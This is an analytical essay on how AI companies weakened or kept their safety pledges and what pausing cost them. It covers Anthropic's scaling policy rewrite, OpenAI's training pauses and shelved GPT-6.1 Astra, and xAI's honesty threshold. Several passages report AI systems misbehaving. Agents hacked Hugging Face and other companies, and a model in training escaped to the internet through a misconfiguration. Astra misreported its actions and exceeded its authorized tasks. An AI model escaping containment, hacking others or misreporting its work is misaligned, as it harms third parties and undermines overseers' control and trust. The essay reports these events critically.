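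Anthropic doesn't seem to have broken its promise to pause. It withdrew the promise before it faced the situation it most feared, which was having to stop while rivals continued. Whether that counts as keeping its word depends on what people understood the promise to be.

### How Anthropic explained the change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). He also presented the new policy as a renewed commitment to safety, arguing that one company's pause doesn't make the world safer if everyone else keeps developing AI at full speed.

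In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three connected reasons. First, its thresholds had proved blurry. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low. But those tests don't show that the risk is high, and an extensive laboratory trial was also ambiguous. Second, the US government had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to provide the protections needed at higher levels by itself. The research group RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

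Anthropic could have solved the problem by defining levels 4 and 5 so loosely that it was sure to meet them. The company said it had rejected this option because loose definitions would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies, gave the fullest defense of the change. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and then spent about a year pushing for it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, he wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards and to try out practices that governments could later require. He also pointed out that METR's original proposal had included an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead.

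Karnofsky thought the old policy had done real good at level 3. Making Claude refuse to help with biological and chemical weapons, even when users try hard to trick it, takes cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He believed Anthropic would not have got as far without a public target. Missing the target would have embarrassed the company, and that was enough pressure that nobody had to threaten to halt training.

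Karnofsky thought the policy had started to do harm at level 4. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way of having the required security by then without stopping, perhaps for years. Since declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but he didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgments.

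Karnofsky's argument is a good one, because a rule that penalizes a company for finding danger gives it a reason not to look. It is also awkward for Anthropic, because the pressure came from what a pause would have cost the business. His account is therefore the best inside evidence that commercial costs were distorting judgments about safety. Removing the penalty makes it easier to write honest reports, but it also means that no one is obliged to stop anymore when a report is alarming.

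Anthropic also claims that pausing alone could make the world less safe, but this is less certain than Anthropic makes it sound. In Gan's model of the race, one lab's restraint lowered the risk even without a common rule. However, the lab in that model gives up only speed, while Anthropic expects that a lab that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind would treat its pause as an opportunity. Nobody has measured whether these effects would outweigh the benefit of restraint.

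### What the critics objected to

Many critics cared less about whether the new policy was wise than about whether Anthropic had benefited from people's belief in the old one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust and noted that Karnofsky had not worked at Anthropic when it made the commitments. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment for which the company should be held accountable, unlike its vaguer assurances about not speeding up AI progress. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself in advance, and that the company was responsible for this.

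Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the labs, wrote that he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader of Mowshowitz's post reasonably asked where Yudkowsky had called it empty beforehand. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in writing in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate the lost returns.

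Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, raised a separate complaint about California's Senate Bill 53. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a second, less detailed document to comply with it. This document set out tiers of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, and the more detailed policy stayed voluntary. If Gallagher is right about the motive, Anthropic promised less in the new document because the law made those promises enforceable.

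On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, and a group of prominent signatories published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation to attract investors and staff. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 prominent signatories at first, and Anthropic did not immediately respond to the newspaper. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported more than 1,000 six days later in *AISN #86*, the organizers' own newsletter.

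The signatories disagree about AI. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants development to stop, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of speeding it up. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also signed. Supporters of slower and faster development can both resent a company that they think benefits from a reputation it hasn't earned, so the breadth of the list is little evidence of which policy would be safer.

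"Weakened" is accurate. "Quietly" is an unfair description of version 3.0, which Anthropic announced with a public explanation of its reasons, but it fits the 2024 footnote and the May 2025 change better. The organizers singled out Anthropic because they consider it the only company that markets itself as a safety company. That is a reason to hold Anthropic to its commitments, but it doesn't show that its rivals kept theirs.

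### OpenAI's promises

In the April 2025 version of its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had adopted a similar clause six months earlier, although commentators treated OpenAI's as a new low.

| Policy | What the company may do if a rival goes ahead without safeguards | Conditions it set itself |
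|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency | Consult governments and publish the case as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Lower its required safeguards | Admit the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Adjust its requirements | Confirm that the risk has changed, say so publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
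| Anthropic, 2026 | Continue without meeting its industry-wide recommendations | Discuss in its risk reports how its safeguards compare with competitors' |

OpenAI's conditions were the tightest of the last three, at least on paper. It has to judge for itself whether it has met them.

In February 2026, OpenAI released a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex and rated it "High" for cybersecurity, a first for any of its models. Gallagher argued that OpenAI's safety framework then required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, and said that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. On that reading, OpenAI can't yet reliably tell when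 the safeguards are required. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both found the wording unambiguous.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with it, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

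Rising costs are a poor excuse here, because the promise applied only to computing power that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the promised amount became a smaller share of the company's total every year. If, for illustration, that total tripled each year, the promised amount would be less than 1% of it after three years. OpenAI could say that it had until 2027 to deliver, or that safety work elsewhere in the company should count. But it published no figures that would let anyone check, and the promise never specified what counted as alignment research.

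### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, to the public in March 2025. It did not publish its report on the model's safety tests until some weeks later. Google said the early release was experimental. Members of the British Parliament later accused it of breaking the promise it had made at the Seoul summit.

A similar dispute followed on February 12, 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations for any update with "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The company then added that it had done further tests and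 found the model safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. Google may well have done the further tests, but the public couldn't see them.

Meta published its first safety policy in February 2025, in time for the deadline set at the Seoul summit. The policy stated more bluntly than most that the company would stop development if a risk became critical. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, listed Meta among the companies that had weakened or dropped such promises.

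xAI has the clearest case of a numerical rule that failed to bind. It met the Seoul deadline only with a draft made up largely of placeholders, and published a fuller policy in August 2025, six months late. In that policy it set a firm limit: it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it appears to believe when someone pressures it. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. It argued that the limit didn't apply to a model for programming. Gallagher replied that a dishonest model is arguably more dangerous when it acts as an agent. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49%, just inside the limit.

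xAI's rule specified a test and a number, so vague language can't explain what happened with Grok Code Fast 1. The rule left open which models it covered, and xAI decided that itself after it had the result.

### What the scorecards measure

Individual cases can mislead, because watchdogs look for failures. Several groups have scored many companies against the same list.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments from 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose this would also score zero, so the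 result shows that outsiders can't verify the promise, but not how many companies broke it.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 policies published under the Seoul commitments against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The policies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The scores measure the quality of the written policies, so a company could score badly and still have kept every commitment in its policy.

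Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They used public material and a survey of the companies to assess 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral each got an F. Anthropic scored 2.66 and xAI 0.65, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

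The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds, and described this as "moving the goalposts". The institute noted that between 2024 and 2026 the same four companies also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models and sought defense partners. The companies thus dropped another restriction that cost them sales, though some executives also argued that democracies need the technology.

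There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the grades. The institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI, and several of its reviewers share its fears. All three companies that failed had also ignored its survey, so part of the gap between them and the others may reflect openness rather than safety. Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies whose customers run the models themselves and add their own controls. The index also doesn't measure whether companies keep their promises, and Anthropic came first five months after dropping its best-known one. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the statement against Anthropic that November, which is consistent with the ranking because the best of nine companies can still be unsafe.

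### Shorter testing

OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4, but in July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date. The Post also reported that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

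The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI sometimes gave testers only days with a new model, when it had previously given them months. People familiar with the testing told the paper that the cause was pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI responded that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

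That answer is partly plausible. A computer can run thousands of test questions overnight, and a company that releases many small updates may need less time to test each one. But some dangers take people weeks to find, for example when biologists work with a model to see how much it helps them. The number of days alone doesn't show whether the testing was adequate. OpenAI could have made this clearer by publishing which tests it had dropped, which it had automated and how many problems each kind had caught. The reports rely on unnamed staff and testers and cover only OpenAI, and nobody has shown that its rivals tested for longer.

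### What departing staff said

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike then joined Anthropic, a competitor, but his complaint about computing power matches what Fortune's sources said, and Altman didn't dispute it.

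Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said both were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety. In a post quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

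Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Coxon resigned and Hubinger stayed, although they agreed about the risk, so it is hard to treat a resignation as evidence that a company is hiding what it knows. A resignation is better evidence of how staff see the company's priorities.

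Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recounted in *AISN #81* that the post spread widely and the heads of frontier labs began calling for a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that the companies saw an opportunity to present themselves as the cautious leaders just when they needed money from investors. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's recent pause in training its most advanced models, and Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for years. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought that talk of extinction suited the companies because it drew attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war.

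Departing employees know things that outsiders don't, but those who speak publicly are a selected group, because people who think their company is behaving well rarely post about it as they leave. Others may stay silent because of their contracts. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it and threatened to take away shares they had already earned if they refused. It dropped the practice after Vox exposed it. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic promised not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. The promise remained when the company rewrote the policy in 2026, though it is easy to keep unless staff have something damaging to say.

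### Cost, new information or loose wording?

A company may weaken a promise because keeping it would lose money or let competitors get ahead. It may have learned something that makes the promise unwise. Or the promise may have been so vague that the company and the public never agreed on what it meant. These explanations can all be true of the same decision, but they lead to different predictions.

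Only some of what Anthropic presented as new information was new. In 2023 it expected its tests to give clearer answers than they did, and it could not have known that a long laboratory trial would fail to settle the biological risk without running it. But the problem of reckless rivals was not new, since Anthropic had discussed them in the first version and decided that they were no excuse. The difficulty of keeping out government spies was not new either. Anthropic had consulted the team that wrote RAND's report before publishing the first version, and Karnofsky writes that he already thought such security unachievable if powerful AI came soon. He supported the target anyway and hoped that someone would "figure something out".

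If companies revised their policies only in response to evidence, one would also expect them to add burdensome requirements about as readily as they remove them. Anthropic did tighten some things. In 2025 it added a threshold for helping state weapons programs, and in 2026 it extended its risk reports to some models that it uses only internally. But most of what it added in 2026 was reporting and planning, which are a fairly light burden, and it removed the duty to stop. Karnofsky's aim was to get "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". A company that writes its policy on that principle will remove the most burdensome requirements first, even if everybody involved is sincere.

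Anthropic's May 2025 change to level 3 security shows how hard it is to tell whether a company changed a commitment because of evidence about risk or because the commitment was too hard to keep. Anthropic said in its changelog that theft by skilled insiders wasn't a major route to harm at that level. Karnofsky says that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both may be correct. To know which reason decided the matter, an outsider would need to see the drafts and find out whether anyone proposed the change before it became clear that the next model would need those protections.

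Vague wording explains much of the dispute over the 20% promise and some of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but it explains less than companies suggest. Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause was fairly precise for level 3, where the company met the requirements at a reasonable cost. It had almost no detail for level 4 and above, where a pause would have hurt the company most. Anthropic deliberately left those levels undefined because it didn't yet know what they would require. The policy also included a procedure for changing it, so a careful reader in 2023 could have seen that the company had promised to pause unless it later decided otherwise. Few people described the commitment that way, and Anthropic benefited from the stronger reading.

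Critics often rely on the order of events. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a blog post by a software engineer, sets the policy beside the company's valuation: about $4 billion when it made the promise, $183 billion in September 2025 with the promise still in force, and $380 billion when it removed the promise, 12 days after closing a funding round. The engineer admits that this can't reveal anyone's intentions. It is also weak evidence that the funding caused the change, because Anthropic's value rose so steeply that almost any change would have followed a funding round. The timeline also leaves out October 2024, when Anthropic first gave itself a way around the pause, well before the largest sums arrived. And Karnofsky had been pushing for the new policy for about a year before the February funding round, so that round can't have started the push.

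Google and Meta have large profits from older businesses and could afford a pause far more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic, but according to the Future of Life Institute, they also weakened their safety commitments. This suggests that fear of falling behind matters more than a shortage of money. The pattern counts against the idea that investors forced Anthropic to change its commitments, and it fits the race models, in which companies cut corners to keep their place however rich they are. It could also mean that all four companies learned the same lesson about bad tests, or that each felt freer to weaken its commitments once another had.

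Internal records would help most: forecasts of when a company expected its next model to cross a threshold, estimates of what a pause would cost, and its safety staff's advice before the change. Courts may obtain some of these from OpenAI in the lawsuits against it. Anthropic has also promised to delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead of everyone else and can't show that the model is safe, which sets a test that outsiders can partly observe. With a clear lead, it could no longer argue that a careless rival would build such a model first, and waiting would mainly mean losing revenue and some of its lead. Anthropic will judge for itself whether it is far enough ahead for the promise to apply.

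## What has it cost companies to slow down or refuse business for safety?

In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its strongest models, and it shelved one that it had planned to release within weeks. Anthropic postponed training its next model and refused terms that the Pentagon wanted. Neither company knew whether its rivals would hold back too, and in the simplest race models, no company slows down while its rivals keep going. These decisions are evidence against the idea that labs simply follow the money, but the strength of that evidence depends on how much the decisions cost the companies.

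A company can present almost any delay as a sacrifice. The claim is most credible when customers would have bought the product as it was, because the company gave up sales. If a flaw would have driven customers away, holding the model back is ordinary quality control. It also matters whether rivals gained an advantage during the delay and whether the company could reverse its decision unnoticed. Outsiders can see that a product hasn't gone on sale, but they can't tell whether a training run was postponed, because only the company knows when it originally planned to start.

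### OpenAI's pauses in training

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, on the models it was preparing for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also paused because it had concluded on August 7 that Astra, its next line of models, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its frontier safety policy. Engineers used the time to isolate the training environments, restrict network access and monitor more of what the models did. Greg Brockman said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during this security work, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman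 warns of AI takeover*.

Despite these measures, on September 20 a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It now trains frontier models with no live internet connection and has its strongest models search for ways to escape the training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

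The two pauses add up to 25 days. If the leading labs are typically about three months apart, that is more than a quarter of the gap. This total overstates the loss because OpenAI continued smaller-scale training in August, but it also leaves out the extra time that the largest run spent on hold.

Some of the cost continues after a pause ends. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. At that rate, monitoring adds $200 million to every $1 billion the company spends on computing for those models.

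OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since agents that cheat and break into other companies' systems are bad for business. It says that stopping hurt it competitively, and cites the pause as the kind of decision it must make without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in making that harm look large, because it supports the common rule OpenAI was asking for in the same statement.

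Even so, a lab's strongest models are about the most valuable thing it can pause in a close race, and OpenAI's competitors did not wait. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into OpenAI's second pause. Anthropic must have done most of the work on that model earlier, so the release was probably not a response to OpenAI's trouble, but customers comparing the two companies that week had a new Claude to try.

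### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October, but said on September 28 that it would not. The model had misreported its actions in some tests and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that for anything to do with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off". Users would have liked Astra better than earlier models in at least one way, because it had overcome what OpenAI calls laziness, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

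Customers who noticed Astra's faults might have switched to a competitor. Florida's attorney general had also asked a court to stop OpenAI from releasing new models without outside safety checks, so it was a bad time to sell a model with known problems. But sales would have started in October, and buyers might have taken months to notice skillful misreporting.

OpenAI lost time but not its whole investment, because it kept the underlying model for further training. It released GPT-6.2 in November. By the end of that month, revenue was running roughly $1 billion a month below OpenAI's internal outlook. If the outlook assumed that Astra would go on sale in October, and if Astra's absence explains the entire gap, then shelving it cost about that much. The real figure is probably well below this rough upper limit, because GPT-6.2 reportedly caused much of the shortfall. Stricter safety requirements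 may have made GPT-6.2 less appealing, in which case some of that shortfall is also a cost of safety.

OpenAI has said that its new requirements slow its releases in general. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public. These reviews are a more lasting commitment than shelving one model, though OpenAI can revise the process at any time.

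### Why Amodei wants to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slower progress. He argued that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him, because the agents had acted together against targets that nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally disobedient group could take over computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

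Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive or cheat in any serious way, so studying those dangers in them was like studying human psychology in bacteria. He believes current models can teach researchers a great deal and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. Anthropic committed by itself only to the one that slows it down least, which is letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. The second step, limits on speed, would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, some of it with legal help from governments. The third would add agreements with authoritarian states.

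That step may still expose trade secrets to evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI were not giving evaluators the full access both had promised. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

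### What Anthropic has held back

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes forced its decisions.

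The best historical example supporting Amodei's claim is the delayed release of the first Claude. Anthropic finished training it in the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 employees, but kept testing it instead of releasing it because Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* says the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Customers would very likely have welcomed Claude, so the delay was more than quality control. But nobody knew in 2022 how popular a chatbot would be, and Amodei knowingly accepted a smaller loss than the one Anthropic ended up with.

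Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote on X that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. In April Anthropic had called the model too dangerous for the public, but an unauthorized group gained access to it on the day of the announcement.

The November essay announced three further restraints. The largest was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in *pretraining* Anthropic's next model. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. The company has already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others, according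 to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues and should make up some of the lost time. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the key passage on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be moving to the next stage as planned. Another replied that a fake pause, announced so publicly, would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

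Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, provides better evidence. Tech Trenches notes that the company had already told investors there that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The blog is scornful of the essay but accepts that Anthropic postponed something, given the legal risk of misleading investors. Only the company still knows the original date and the decision about when to resume.

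Better security also protects Anthropic's own property, since a thief who copied the weights could use or sell a model that was very expensive to train. The delay would therefore make some commercial sense even for a company unconcerned about catastrophe, although most companies in a race would try to improve their security without stopping.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei wrote that setbacks to internal and commercial launches had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause mainly protects people who aren't customers, and anyone can see whether Anthropic is keeping to it. But the company had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks earlier, so for now it has new products to sell. The pause will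 cost more the longer it lasts and the more its rivals release.

Under the third restraint, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. If a new model would let researchers work 20% faster than the previous one did, Anthropic loses just under three days of research per model by waiting. That loss will grow as AI does more of the work, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, decides for itself which research counts as safety, and could drop the rule without any visible change in its products.

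### How much time the delays buy

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI by two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying one training run while the rest of its research continues.

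The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. The table compares it with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) is the source for the last column. It also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the estimates aren't independent.

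| Wait before a new model helps with research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The effect adds up because the wait recurs with each new model. It stays modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse.

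The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) likens Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland also thinks a few months would be far too short, and that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China.

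These estimates measure only how much the delay postpones dangerous abilities. Amodei's stated purpose was to make the next model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks of work by well over a hundred people might achieve that even if dangerous abilities arrive at almost the same date. If the estimates are right, Anthropic also gives up only a few days of progress, though customers may have to wait several weeks longer for the next product.

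A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave a reason a sincere company might still prefer short delays. Suppose that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the most careful lab develops it first, and a 60% chance if any other lab does. The most careful lab would then do harm by dropping out. The weakness of this argument is that every lab can believe it is the most careful one.

### Putting a price on six weeks

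According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. The company took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. At that rate, delaying a new model by six weeks would cost nearly $0.8 billion in sales for every 10% the model would have added to them. That is more than the company's operating loss for the quarter, but only about 1% of what it raised by selling shares in November.

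The delay would cost Anthropic more if customers moved to a rival during the gap and stayed there, and less if the company made up time in the later stages of training. Each week of delay also forfeits more progress than it used to. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, six weeks without progress would forfeit as much improvement as twelve weeks would have a year earlier.

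OpenAI's statements differ on how much slowing down costs it. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, has said that slower releases would not hurt the company's growth, but in its statement on common standards OpenAI stresses the competitive cost of pausing. Friar has reason to reassure investors, and OpenAI has reason to emphasize what it gives up by acting alone because it wants its rivals bound by the same rules. The company's flat revenue in October and November doesn't show how much delay costs, since OpenAI had both a late model and a disappointing one, and either could have held revenue back.

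Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, WPXI reported. Investors did not seem worried about the company's delay, but the rise is poor evidence that caution costs companies nothing. The prospectus had disclosed the delay five weeks earlier, so the share price probably reflected it already. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic joined a major stock index at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

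Restraint also has some benefits that never appear as revenue. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, and he calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, Anthropic makes up for part of its lost sales by attracting talented staff, so its caution costs less than those sales alone and is more likely to last.

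### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon, one of its customers, would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Courts have since split over the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

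The contract was small by Anthropic's present standards. When the company announced it in July 2025, it was worth up to $200 million over two years, only slightly more than Anthropic took in per day in the third quarter of 2026. The designation could cost Anthropic far more, because companies that sell to the Pentagon may avoid Claude to protect their own contracts. Other government customers can also see from it what may happen if they rely on a supplier that sets conditions.

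This refusal is harder to explain by profit than the shelving of Astra. The buyer had no complaint about the model, most of the people the restrictions protect are not customers, and Anthropic could not quietly give way while fighting the case in court. The refusal may have won Anthropic some goodwill among staff and customers who dislike military uses of AI. It was also narrow, since Anthropic had already relaxed its earlier limits on military work and objected here to only two uses.

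### Google, Meta and xAI

Google and Meta have had incidents similar to OpenAI's. After The Wall Street Journal asked about it, Google disclosed on September 18 that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability. Meta said in August that a misconfigured test had let its Muse model reach the internet, where it hacked another company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these cases alongside three break-ins that Anthropic found by reviewing 141,000 of its own test runs.

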